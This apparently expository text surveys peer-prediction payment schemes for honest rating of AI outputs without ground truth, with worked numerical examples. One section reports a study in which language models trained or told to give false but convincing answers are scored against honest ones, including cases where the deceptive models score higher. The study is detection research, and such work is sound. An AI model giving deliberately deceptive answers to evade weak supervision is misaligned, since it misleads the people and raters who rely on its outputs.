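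Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, design mechanisms for experts like the chemist. Their example question is which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, while experts know that it is Maine and also know what most people will guess. The mechanisms collect an expert's answer and predictions of what less informed people will say, and pay more for the higher level of information. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that people who know more can predict the answers of people who know less, which seems plausible for the chemist.

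### A version for three raters

Companies rarely collect hundreds of labels for one output, and the serum can reward lies when there are few raters. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) shows this with an example of three raters. In the finite version of the formula, the payer adds two imaginary answers, one "harmful" and one "not harmful", to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With three raters in the running example, each comparison leaves only one other answer for estimating the share of "harmful". The estimate is two thirds if that answer was "harmful" and one third if it was not. Both are far above the 15% that a rater without a flag predicts, so "harmful" looks surprisingly common either way. A rater who found nothing wrong therefore expects an information score of −0.59 for saying so and +1.51 for answering "harmful" instead.

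Witkowski and Parkes's *robust Bayesian truth serum* works with three or more raters, but only for questions with two possible answers. It uses the same two questions and scores each rater in four steps.

1. The payer picks a second rater as the reference and a third as the peer.
2. It takes the reference rater's prediction y and finds the distance d from y to 0 or 1, whichever is closer.
3. If the first rater said "harmful", the payer raises the prediction to y + d. If the rater said "not harmful", it lowers it to y − d. Witkowski and Parkes call the result a *shadow posterior*.
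4. The payer scores the shadow posterior under the quadratic rule, with the peer's label as the outcome. It scores the rater's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores.

The table compares the shadow posteriors with what the first rater would believe about the peer after learning the reference rater's signal as well.

| First rater's signal | Reference rater's prediction | Belief about the peer given both signals | Shadow after "harmful" | Shadow after "not harmful" |
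|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 40% | 55% | 80% | 0% |
| Flag | 15% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| No flag | 40% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| No flag | 15% | 12% | 30% | 0% |

The honest shadow is closer to the belief in every row. This holds in general because the two shadows lie equally far above and below the reference rater's prediction, and the belief is always above that prediction when the rater has a flag and below it otherwise. Under the quadratic rule, a rater expects to earn more from the closer shadow. Averaged over the reference rater's possible signals, a rater with a flag expects 0.75 for reporting it and 0.60 for hiding it. A rater without a flag expects 0.85 for reporting none and about 0.81 for falsely reporting one.

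The robust Bayesian truth serum never gives a negative score, whereas the original can impose an unlimited penalty for a prediction of 0 or 100%. The robust version still requires raters to share a common prior. Another mechanism by Witkowski and Parkes removes that requirement by asking raters for a prediction both before and after they examine the item. A company could do this easily because it controls when raters see an output, but raters would have to answer an extra question for each one.

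### Reports in sequence

The raters so far have worked separately. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have them report one after another, each seeing all the earlier reports. Each gives a probability that the output is harmful. After every report, the process ends with some fixed probability, and the last report stands in for the truth. If the last report is r, a rater who moved the probability from q₀ to q earns

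r · ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

The last few raters receive a flat fee instead, because a rater who reports just before the final rater could profit by misleading them. Suppose the first rater finds nothing wrong and only one more rater follows. An honest report of 0.1 earns the first rater 0.04 on average. If the first rater falsely reports 0.6, the second takes this for a real flag and the final report averages 0.475, so the first rater earns 0.16 by lying. If two more raters follow, their signals dilute the effect of the lie, and the first rater earns slightly less than zero by lying. Later raters may need a longer gap before the end.

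Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium if the gap is long enough. They assume that raters share a prior, that signals are independent given the truth, and that every signal is at least somewhat informative. If all raters repeat the previous number, they earn nothing.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the design as sequential peer prediction rather than a true market, and is sceptical of self-resolving markets. It discusses a market on scientific replications that predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled the market at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. But the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so their accuracy is not evidence that such a market works when traders know it will settle at its own prices. The review compares a market without an outside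 outcome to a financial bubble. The equilibrium proof partly answers this concern, because honest later raters would tie the final report to the truth. But raters must first believe that later raters will be honest. Srinivasan and colleagues left tests with real participants for future work.

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) bases a market's outcome on evidence that other people can inspect. In its main example, traders bet on which language model is better at a task and submit test questions as evidence. The more of these questions a model answers correctly, the more likely the market is to declare it the winner. The questions must themselves be checked. A language model does this, and traders can stake money to dispute its decisions.

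### A third party who predicts

Schoenebeck and Yu use three people. The *source* and the *target* each label the output. The *expert* predicts the target's label, then sees the source's label and predicts again, giving the target's actual label probability Q the first time and Q⁺ the second. The expert earns ln Q + ln Q⁺, which rewards honesty in both predictions. The source earns ln Q⁺ − 3 ln Q, and the target earns nothing. The payer assigns these two roles at random after collecting the labels, so both raters have a reason to be honest.

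The source cannot influence Q, so only the second prediction matters when the source chooses a label. In the running example, an expert who flagged the output initially gives the target a 40% chance of having flagged it. This rises to 55% if the source says "harmful" and falls to 30% otherwise. Averaged over what the expert might have seen, a source who flagged the output improves the expert's logarithmic score by 0.06 by reporting the flag and worsens it by 0.06 by hiding it.

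The three payments add up to 2 ln Q⁺ − 2 ln Q. In an honest equilibrium, this total averages twice the *mutual information* between the two labels given the expert's signal, which measures how much each label helps to predict the other once that signal is known. Replacing a signal with a function of it, even a random one, cannot increase mutual information. Honest raters and experts therefore earn more in total than in any other equilibrium, except those in which everyone merely swaps the names of the labels, where the total is the same.

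A second version pays the target ln Q⁺ − ln Q, which is positive when the better-informed prediction gives the target's label a higher probability. This payment works because, under the logarithmic rule, the source's and target's labels are equally useful for predicting each other. The quadratic rule lacks this symmetry, and Schoenebeck and Yu give a three-label example in which a target would earn 0.099 by lying and 0.088 by being honest. The Bayesian truth serum is a special case for large crowds, where Q is another rater's prediction and Q⁺ is the actual share of raters who gave the label.

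The raters can differ in skill and standards, and their signals need not be independent given the truth. However, the raters and the expert must share a prior, and the expert must know which rater is the target. An expert who has read the output can also take into account that two raters usually agree about medical advice but not about jokes.

Predictions take time, and some mechanisms avoid them by comparing raters' labels across many outputs. Schoenebeck and Yu suggest having a learning algorithm make the predictions instead of an expert, so that people would only have to supply labels.

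### A language model as the expert

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used language models in all three roles. Several models answered the same question, and a separate expert model calculated the probability of one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer. The second model, the source, was scored by the difference between the two log-probabilities. They used 37,079 questions from 85 fields and consulted the correct answers only to check the results.

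In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores over those with low ones then restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

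Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer prediction scores could tell honest models from models instructed to give false but convincing answers. Judges that graded the answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. They suggest that a weak expert, unable to solve the problem alone, relies more on the source, so a misleading source harms the expert's predictions more and its own score falls further.

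Depending on the pair of models, the honest model scored higher than its deceptive twin on between 44% and 81% of questions. The correlation between scores and correct answers was −0.16 with an expert of 7 billion parameters and +0.24 with a judge of the same size. When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, an expert of this size gave the deceptive ones higher scores. A much smaller expert did better when most participants were deceptive, though not consistently.

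The method's guarantee depends on the expert's probabilities being accurate, and nothing ensures that a small language model's probabilities are accurate for answers of several hundred words. The method has worked in experiments, but a payer would have to test it again for each new expert and type of question.

The study used no human raters. The models wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words, which gave the expert far more information than a one-word label would. Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to lie, so the comparisons test how well the scores detect lies, not whether payment would persuade a person to stop lying. The questions also had known answers, and the scores tracked accuracy best in fields such as mathematics, where the correlation across models and topics was 0.80. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.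 This is a poor sign for questions about harm, which also depend on context and judgement.

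## Paying for correlation across many tasks

A company with thousands of outputs to label does not need predictions. It can use raters' labels on other outputs to estimate how often two raters would agree by chance, which it could not do with a single output. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) used this idea to design a payment scheme for yes-or-no questions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) gives a much shorter proof that the scheme works and extends it to more than two labels.

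### Subtracting chance agreement

The scheme has four steps.

1. The payer gives two raters several outputs each, at least three in total, with at least one in common.
2. After collecting the labels, it picks an output that both raters labelled as the *bonus task*.
3. It picks two *penalty tasks*, one from the first rater's other outputs and a different one from the peer's.
4. Each rater earns 1 unit if their labels on the bonus task match, and loses 1 unit if the first rater's label on one penalty task matches the peer's label on the other.

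In the running example, two honest raters give the same label to 76% of outputs. On two unrelated outputs, their labels match with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Each rater therefore earns 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 units on average. If both always say "not harmful", they match on both the bonus task and the penalty tasks, so they earn 0.

The scheme also rewards honesty on each individual label. Suppose a rater judges an output harmful, and the output is equally likely to become a bonus task or a penalty task. Reporting "harmful" matches the peer with probability 0.40 in a bonus task and 0.20 in a penalty task, a difference of +0.20. If the rater instead reports nothing wrong, the difference is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. For a rater who found nothing wrong, the difference is 0.85 − 0.80 = +0.05 for reporting that and −0.05 for reporting "harmful".

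A rater should thus report "harmful" whenever the peer is more likely than usual to do the same. The peer truth serum has the same cut-off, but it requires the payer to know the peer's usual rate of "harmful" reports, which the penalty tasks supply here. That rate is 12.5% when 5% of outputs are harmful and 40% when 60% are. Honesty is best in both cases, which no fixed cut-off could achieve.

One formula covers all the ways of misreporting. Let d₁ be the share of flagged outputs that the first rater reports as harmful, minus the share of unflagged outputs that they report as harmful. Let d₂ be the same difference for the peer. Each rater then earns on average

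0.08 · d₁ · d₂.

Honesty gives a difference of 1, and any strategy that ignores the output gives 0. A peer who hides half of their flags has d₂ = 0.5, which halves the pay, but honesty is still the best choice. Under Miller and colleagues' method, honesty was no longer the best choice once the peer reported fewer than 69% of flags. If both raters swap the two labels, both differences are −1 and they earn the full 0.08. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme is *strongly truthful*, which means that only such a relabelling by both raters pays as much as honesty.

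*Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, by Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, simulates populations of raters who gradually switch to strategies that earn more. Under agreement pay, a population that started at least half honest could still end up giving the same label to everything. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme with two labels, the raters became honest because honest raters earned more. If a share h of raters are honest and the rest always give the same label, the formula pays an honest rater 0.08h on average and the others 0.

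These results assume that raters' labels are correlated only through their judgments of the output. Two raters who both flag long answers, or who both paste in the same AI model's verdict, also agree more often on the same output than on different ones, and the scheme pays them for it. The payments are also noisy. Each is 1, 0 or −1, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. After 100 bonus tasks on separate outputs, an honest rater has roughly a 10% chance of a total below zero, which will deter risk-averse raters.

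### More than two labels

Suppose raters label each output "severe", "mild" or "harmless". For each pair of labels, the example table shows how often the pair occurs on the same output, minus how often it would occur if the raters' labels were independent. Shnayder and Agarwal's group call such a table the *Delta matrix*.

| First rater | Peer: severe | Peer: mild | Peer: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
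| Severe | 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.03 | 0.04 − 0.02 = +0.02 | 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05 |
| Mild | 0.04 − 0.02 = +0.02 | 0.08 − 0.04 = +0.04 | 0.08 − 0.14 = −0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.02 − 0.07 = −0.05 | 0.08 − 0.14 = −0.06 | 0.60 − 0.49 = +0.11 |

If the payer rewards only identical labels, honest raters earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.18. If both report "mild" even when they judge the harm severe, they also earn the two cells of 0.02 where one judged it mild and the other severe, for a total of 0.22. They therefore earn more by not distinguishing severe harm from mild harm.

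The problem arises whenever a rater's label makes it more likely than usual that the peer gave a particular different label, as tends to happen with neighbouring grades on a scale. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 assessments across 104 peer-grading questions from online courses. About two thirds of the questions with three grades had the problem, as did all of those with more grades.

Their solution, *correlated agreement*, counts two labels as a match if the pair's cell in the Delta matrix is positive. "Severe" and "mild" now match each other, and the rest of the scheme stays the same. Honest raters earn the sum of the positive cells, 0.22.

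The payment for any pair of strategies is a sum of cells, with each cell counted either fully or not at all. Honest raters get the total of the positive cells, which is the largest such sum possible. Every row and column adds up to zero, so a rater who ignores the output earns 0 whatever the peer does. Correlated agreement is therefore *informed truthful*, meaning that no pair of strategies pays more than honesty, and any pair in which at least one rater ignores their signal pays strictly less.

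Informed truthfulness is weaker than strong truthfulness. In the example, raters who merge "severe" and "mild" no longer earn more than honest raters, but they earn the same 0.22. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best against an honest peer if no two rows and no two columns of the matrix have the same pattern of signs. The rows for "severe" and "mild" have the same pattern. On a five-point scale where each grade correlates positively only with itself and its neighbours, all five rows have different patterns.

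The payer needs to know only the signs of the matrix's entries. It can estimate these from the reports by splitting the outputs in half and using the signs estimated from each half to score the other. Raters might then gain a little by misreporting, and the number of outputs needed to keep that gain below a given limit grows with the cube of the number of labels.

### Paying for mutual information

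Kong and Schoenebeck found a general principle behind such schemes. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) states it as paying each rater the mutual information between their reports and a peer's. Mutual information here can be any measure that is zero when the reports are independent and that never increases when a signal is *garbled*, meaning replaced by a possibly random function of itself.

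Any strategy other than reporting a rater's signal garbles it. If the average payment equals a measure of correlation that garbling cannot increase, a rater earns at least as much on average by reporting honestly as by any other strategy, whatever the peer does with their own signal. The standard measure is Shannon's mutual information, which is 0.028 for two honest raters in the running example and falls to 0.012 if one of them hides half of their flags.

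The payer cannot pay this amount directly, because it depends on probabilities the payer doesn't know. The payer sees only a limited number of reports, and mutual information calculated from a small sample is misleading. If the payer calculates Shannon's measure from two shared outputs, the result is ln 2, about 0.69, when each rater used both labels, and 0 otherwise. Honest raters would then average 0.095 units, and raters who tossed coins would average 0.17.

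The payer needs an *unbiased estimator*, a payment formula whose average equals the measure whatever the probabilities are. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) explain which measures have one. The probability of any particular set of reports on k outputs is a product of k probabilities, so the average payment is a polynomial of degree at most k. Shannon's measure contains logarithms and is not a polynomial, so no formula that uses a fixed number of outputs can match it on average.

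### The determinant mechanism

Kong found a measure that does have an unbiased estimator. The payer calculates the payment as follows.

1. Two raters label the same outputs, each in their own random order and without communicating. They need at least twice as many outputs as there are labels, so at least four for a yes-or-no question.
2. The payer divides the outputs into two batches, each with at least as many outputs as there are labels.
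3. For each batch, it counts how often each pair of labels occurred and arranges the counts in a square matrix.
4. It calculates the determinant of each matrix. With two labels, this is the number of outputs both raters flagged times the number neither flagged, minus the number only the first rater flagged times the number only the peer flagged.
5. It pays each rater the product of the two determinants. If there are several peers, it adds up the products.

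For example, suppose that in a batch of ten outputs, both raters flag one, each flags one that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining seven. The determinant is 1 × 7 − 1 × 1 = 6. If the other batch has a determinant of 5, each rater earns 6 × 5 = 30 units.

The payer never estimates how common harm is or how good the raters are. In the running example, the determinant of the underlying probabilities is

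0.08 × 0.68 − 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.04.

In a batch of n outputs, the determinant of the counts averages n(n − 1) times this. The batches are independent, so the average payment is the product of their two averages. It is (2 × 0.04)² = 0.0064 units with two outputs in each batch, and (90 × 0.04)² = 12.96 units with ten. In both cases, the average payment is 0.04² (0.0016) times a known constant.

If the raters are not honest, the average payment becomes the same constant times (0.04 · d₁ · d₂)². Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays 2 × 0.04 · d₁ · d₂ on average, so for yes-or-no questions the determinant mechanism in effect pays the square of the same quantity. Because squaring removes the sign, a rater whose peer swaps the labels loses nothing by being honest under the determinant mechanism, but would lose money under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme.

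With three or more informative raters whose signals are independent given the truth, the payments also rank the raters correctly on average. Kong proves that the difference between two raters' expected payments is proportional to the difference in their quality, measured by the squared determinant of the joint distribution matrix of a rater's reports and the right answers. Scoring rules with an observed outcome also rank raters by accuracy, so these payments keep that benefit, but only under the independence assumption.

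In small samples, however, random variation is much larger than the differences. With four outputs, honest raters in the example gain 1 unit 1.3% of the time, lose 1 unit 0.6% of the time and otherwise get nothing. Aznag and colleagues derive the least variable formula for a fixed number of outputs by averaging over every way of forming the batches. For four outputs, it pays 8/3 if each rater uses each label twice and the raters agree on all four outputs or disagree on all four. It pays −4/3 if the four possible pairs of labels occur once each, and otherwise 0. In the example, this formula reduces the standard deviation from about 21 times the mean to 16 times, so the payer would still need many more outputs.

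### Which strategies honesty beats

The determinant mechanism is *dominantly truthful*. In Kong's definition, this means that honesty maximises a rater's expected payment whatever strategies the others use. It also means that if at least one informative peer is honest, honesty pays strictly more in expectation than any other strategy except a relabelling, such as always swapping "harmful" and "not harmful". A peer is informative if the matrix of joint probabilities for their signals and the rater's has a nonzero determinant.

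This property is stronger than a truthful equilibrium. It also doesn't require raters to share a prior, only to regard the outputs as similar before seeing them. It is weaker than a strictly proper scoring rule with an observed outcome, because honest raters do not always earn strictly more. If every peer always says "not harmful", a rater earns 0 with any strategy. The definition also leaves out the effort that rating takes, since no payment based on peers' reports can make work worthwhile if the peers do none.

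The word "dominantly" covers only *consistent* strategies, in which each rater applies the same rule to every output separately. The rule may be random, but it cannot depend on the rater's other signals or on the output's place in the batch. Real raters may well break this condition. One who has flagged three outputs in a row may hesitate to flag a fourth, and one who sees the whole batch first can choose all the labels together.

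Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, showed that if the peers are consistent, honesty is still a best response, even for a rater who can look at every output before choosing any label. With two outputs per batch, a rater can expect to earn something only if their signals differ within each batch. The rater then has only two useful choices in each batch, to report both signals honestly or to swap them, and being honest in both batches is as good as any other combination.

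The guarantee fails if the peers are not consistent. Suppose the peer ignores the outputs and answers "harmful, not harmful, harmful, not harmful" to the four tasks. An honest rater paired with this peer averages 0, but a rater who gives the same pattern earns 1 unit every time. In Frongillo's example, where half of the outputs are harmful and raters never make mistakes, two honest raters average 1/4 unit. In the running example, two honest raters average 0.0064, so agreeing on the pattern pays more than 150 times as much as honesty.

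The mechanism's first step, shuffling the outputs separately for each rater, protects against this pattern because labels that depend on an output's position then earn nothing on average. Raters could still coordinate by basing the pattern on something they can all see in the outputs.

### How few outputs are enough

The determinant mechanism needs at least four shared outputs for a yes-or-no question. Aznag and colleagues prove that no measure of mutual information works with fewer, because the only one that has an unbiased estimator is zero everywhere. With four or five outputs, only the squared determinant and rescaled versions of it have an unbiased estimator.

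The average payment must be a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of outputs. It must be zero whenever the reports are independent, which for two labels means whenever the determinant is zero, so the determinant must be a factor. The average payment can never be negative, but the determinant can be, so the determinant must appear squared. The squared determinant has degree four, so three outputs are too few, and with four the average payment must be a constant multiple of the squared determinant. With five outputs, the degree would also allow a linear factor, but that factor must stay the same when raters swap labels, and only a constant does.

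With six outputs, other measures become possible. Aznag and colleagues give an example that multiplies the squared determinant by a factor that grows when raters use one label more than the other. That factor is 1.72 in the running example.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme needs only three outputs because its average payment is not a mutual information in this sense. The payment's average is negative when the raters' labels are negatively correlated, so the payer has to assume they are not. That assumption is usually plausible when two people judge the same output by the same instructions.

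*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the results to more labels. If both raters choose among n labels, the payer needs at least 2n shared outputs, and the determinant mechanism works with exactly that many. If one rater has more labels than the other, any scheme that uses a fixed number of outputs, pays nothing for independent reports and never rewards garbling must pay the rater with more labels zero on average. For example, a company could not use such a scheme to pay someone who gives one to five stars by comparing them with someone who answers yes or no.

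The payments also shrink rapidly as labels are added. In the three-label example, the determinant of the probabilities is 0.0008. With six outputs, the average payment is (6 × 0.0008)², or about 0.00002 units, although any nonzero payment is at least 1 unit in size. With three or more labels, the determinant can be zero even when the raters' signals are related, and honest raters then earn nothing on average.

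Kong also offers a payment that uses four outputs and works for any number of labels. Its average is the sum of the squared cells of the Delta matrix, which is positive whenever the raters' signals are related at all. The payment discourages random relabelling and answers that ignore the output, but not every garbling. Like simple agreement minus chance, it can pay raters more for erasing a distinction that the company asked them to make. In the three-label example, two honest raters average 0.0276 each, but both average 0.0364 if one of them starts saying "mild" for "severe".

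### Scoring rules and a random number of outputs

Proper scoring rules provide another family of measures. Suppose the payer forecasts the peer's label, first without the rater's report and then with it. The average improvement in the forecast's score measures how informative the report is about the peer's label. Aznag and colleagues prove that, for every proper scoring rule, this improvement is zero when reports are independent and cannot rise when the rater garbles their signal. If the rule is strictly proper, the improvement falls whenever garbling changes what the report implies about the peer's label.

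In the running example, the forecast is 0.20 without the report and 0.40 or 0.15 with it. Under the quadratic rule, the average improvement in score is 0.2 × 0.20² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.01 units. The same 0.01 appears in Miller and colleagues' method, where honest raters earn 0.85 on average and a constant forecast of 0.20 would earn 0.84. Under the logarithmic rule, the average improvement is Shannon's mutual information.

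Miller and colleagues' payer could calculate the improvement because it knew the forecasts. Without them, none of these measures has an unbiased estimator on a fixed number of outputs, except trivial ones that are always zero. For the quadratic rule, the payer can get around this by letting the number of outputs vary:

1. The two raters label shared outputs one at a time until the first rater repeats the label they gave to the first output.
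2. The first rater earns 1 unit if the peer's labels on those two outputs match.
3. The first rater loses 1 unit if the peer's labels on the first and second outputs match.

In the example, the peer gives two outputs the same label with probability 0.70 when the first rater did so, and with probability 0.68 in general. The average payment is 0.02, twice the figure above because it counts the errors in the forecasts for both labels. To pay the peer, the company reverses the roles. With two possible labels, the method needs three outputs on average, but if the first is flagged, the raters have to label five more on average to get a second flag.

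A faster version needs only three outputs on average, however many labels there are, but raters can exploit it. If both raters repeat their first labels on the second output, the payment grows with the number of further outputs until the first rater uses that label again. A rater who notices this can earn more by avoiding the label for longer. The slower version doesn't tie the payment to the number of outputs, though Aznag and colleagues warn that it may be open to other strategies that span several outputs.

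The average number of outputs per rater is also a poor guide to a scheme's quality. A payer can lower this average by running any scheme on a small random fraction of raters, paying them proportionally more, and paying the rest nothing after a single output. The average payment stays the same, but individual payments become even more erratic.

### Judgements finer than the labels

All these schemes assume that a rater's private conclusion is one of the labels on offer. The chemist who recognises a toxic recipe knows more than any of those labels conveys. She expects one peer in five to notice the danger, which is the same rate at which peers flag outputs in general. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme would therefore pay her nothing on average, whether she reported the harm or hid it.

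Ordinary raters also have finer impressions than "harmful" or "not harmful", and the company usually wants them to flag an output only if its harm exceeds some threshold. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model each rater's impression as a number and ask which thresholds raters would keep using if those at the borderline acted in their own interest.

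In one model, a rater's impression of an output is the sum of a part that all raters share and a personal error, each following a standard normal distribution. Suppose the company asks raters to flag an output only when their impression is above 1, which is true of 24% of outputs. A rater whose impression is just above 1 believes there is a 34% chance that the peer's impression is also above 1. Because this is less than half, a rater paid for agreement does better by not flagging. When borderline raters stop flagging, the effective threshold rises, and the same reasoning then applies to raters at the new threshold, until nobody flags anything.

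Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, the rater compares 34% with the usual rate of 24% and gains by flagging. Raters just below the threshold start to flag too, and the threshold falls until it reaches 0, where raters flag half of all outputs. The labels still carry information, but the company no longer decides how harmful an output must be before a rater flags it.

Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits for correlated agreement, the determinant mechanism and Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum. In many cases only one threshold is stable, and it depends on how the raters' impressions vary, not on the instructions. They suggest collecting more labels than the company needs, such as "low", "medium" and "high", and scoring them by correlated agreement, after which the company decides which labels count as "harmful". In the normal model, this gives the company a wider choice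 of stable thresholds than a yes-or-no question does.

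## Correcting the score for errors in the peer's report

Raters who report a probability don't have to reduce their judgement to a coarse label, and the payer can use an ordinary scoring rule again. But that rule needs an outcome to score against, and none is revealed. If the payer substitutes a peer's label, the quadratic rule rewards raters for predicting the peer. In the running example, a rater who flags an output thinks it has a 60% chance of being harmful, but would earn the most by reporting 40%, the chance that the peer flags it too. Liu and colleagues also use the peer's label in place of the truth, but they adjust the payments to cancel out the peer's errors.

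### The corrected score

Let e₁ be the share of harmful outputs that the peer misses, and e₀ the share of harmless outputs that the peer flags. The payer wants to pay A if the peer flags the output and B if not, so that a rater who reports probability q earns the ordinary score on average, whether the output is harmful or harmless:

(1 − e₁) · A + e₁ · B = S(q, 1)
e₀ · A + (1 − e₀) · B = S(q, 0).

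Solving the two equations gives

A rater reports q, the probability that the correct label is 1, and is scored against a peer's report, which may be wrong. Let S(q, y) be a strictly proper score for q when the correct label is y. Let e₁ be the probability that the peer reports 0 when the correct label is 1, and e₀ the probability that the peer reports 1 when the correct label is 0. The rater receives A if the peer reports 1 and B if the peer reports 0, where
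A = [(1 − e₀) · S(q, 1) − e₁ · S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
B = [(1 − e₁) · S(q, 0) − e₀ · S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).
If e₁ + e₀ ≠ 1 and the two raters' reports are independent given the correct label, the expected payment for a report q equals S(q, y), the score the rater would have received against the correct label.

Liu and colleagues call this a *surrogate scoring rule*. They adapted it from machine learning, where it corrects for mislabelled training examples. It works unless e₁ + e₀ = 1, when the peer's label carries no information.

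In the running example, e₁ = 0.4 and e₀ = 0.1, so the payments are

A = [0.9 · S(q, 1) − 0.4 · S(q, 0)] / 0.5 = 1.8 · S(q, 1) − 0.8 · S(q, 0)
B = [0.6 · S(q, 0) − 0.1 · S(q, 1)] / 0.5 = 1.2 · S(q, 0) − 0.2 · S(q, 1).

If the output is harmful, the peer flags it with probability 0.6, and the average payment is

0.6A + 0.4B = (1.08 − 0.08) · S(q, 1) + (0.48 − 0.48) · S(q, 0) = S(q, 1).

If the output is harmless, the average is 0.1A + 0.9B, which equals S(q, 0) in the same way. A rater who believes that the output is harmful with probability p therefore expects a score of p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0), as if the payer could see the truth. Since S is strictly proper, the best report is q = p.

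With the quadratic rule, the payments are as follows.

| Report q | Peer flags | Peer does not flag | Expected after a flag | Expected after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.45 | 1.15 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | −0.12 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 1.80 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The expected payments for honest reports, 0.76 and 0.91, are the same as with an observed outcome.

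These payments depend on the peer's error rates but not on how common harmful outputs are. They therefore still reward honesty if only 5% of the next batch is harmful, unlike the fixed payments of Miller and colleagues. Raters also don't need to share a prior, because each is scored on their own belief about the output.

### Estimating error rates without answers

The payer still needs e₁ and e₀, and Liu and colleagues estimate them from how often raters flag the same output. Let π be the unknown share of harmful outputs. If errors are independent given the truth, the chances that one, two or three randomly chosen raters all flag an output are

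α = π(1 − e₁) + (1 − π)e₀
β = π(1 − e₁)² + (1 − π)e₀²
γ = π(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − π)e₀³.

The payer can measure all three from the reports. In the running example, out of 1,000 outputs, one given rater flags 200, two given raters both flag 80, and three all flag 44. The payer then calculates

a = (γ − αβ) / (β − α²) = 0.028 / 0.04 = 0.7
b = (αγ − β²) / (β − α²) = 0.0024 / 0.04 = 0.06.

The two flag rates sum to 0.7 and have a product of 0.06, so they are the solutions of x² − 0.7x + 0.06 = 0, which are 0.6 and 0.1. An overall flag rate of 0.2 then implies that 20% of outputs belong to the group that raters flag 60% of the time.

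Two raters per output would not be enough. The counts of 200 and 80 also fit a batch in which half of the outputs are harmful, each rater catches 40% of those, and nobody flags a harmless output. Only the third count distinguishes the two cases, because all three raters would flag 32 outputs in this batch instead of 44. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) notes that other researchers also found that each item needs at least three informative labels. A fourth rater adds no new equation, because α, β and γ already determine every higher rate of agreement.

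The equations don't determine which group is the harmful one. The counts would be the same if 80% of outputs were harmful and raters all reversed their answers, flagging 10% of the harmful outputs and 60% of the harmless ones. The payer must therefore also know whether harmful outputs make up more or less than half of the batch.

The full mechanism has four steps.

1. The payer gives each output to at least three raters, and each reports a probability of harm.
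2. To score one rater's report, it picks another rater of the same output and turns that rater's probability into a flag by a random draw. A report of 0.6 becomes a flag 60% of the time.
3. It estimates the error rates of these flags across all outputs, leaving out the reports of the rater it is scoring.
4. It pays the corrected score, or nothing if the estimated error rates add up to 1 or come very close to it.

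The random draw adds errors. In the running example, honest peers report 0.6 or 0.1, and drawing flags with these probabilities raises e₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and e₀ from 0.1 to 0.15. Here the payer could avoid the added errors by counting every report above 0.5 as a flag.

Estimates from small batches are rough. If chance produced 40 triple flags among the 1,000 outputs instead of 44, with the other counts unchanged, the payer would estimate that 28% of outputs were harmful and that raters caught 52% of them. According to Liu and colleagues, these errors shrink with the square root of the number of outputs, and another shrinks as the number of raters grows.

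### In what sense honesty is dominant

With enough outputs and raters, the mechanism is *dominant uniform strategy truthful*. An honest report maximises a rater's expected pay whatever the peers do, as long as every rater uses a consistent strategy. The determinant mechanism has the same property. Honest reporting is strictly best if the peers' average report differs between harmful and harmless outputs.

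This does not require any peer to be honest. If every peer hides half of their flags, the payer finds flag rates of 0.3 and 0.05 instead of 0.6 and 0.1 and adjusts the payments, so an honest rater still averages 0.88 units. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, the same behaviour halved an honest rater's pay. If every peer swaps the labels, 1 − e₁ − e₀ becomes negative and the formula swaps them back. Because of the extra fact about the prior, a rater who swapped too would lose money, whereas the determinant mechanism would pay them as much as an honest rater.

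For a finite number of outputs, Liu and colleagues prove dominance only when the scoring rule is bounded and raters choose from a fixed list of probabilities, such as whole percentages. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 61% instead of 60% lowers a rater's average score by 0.0001 units. The estimation error must fall below 0.0001 before reporting the exact percentage is strictly best, although larger lies become unprofitable much sooner.

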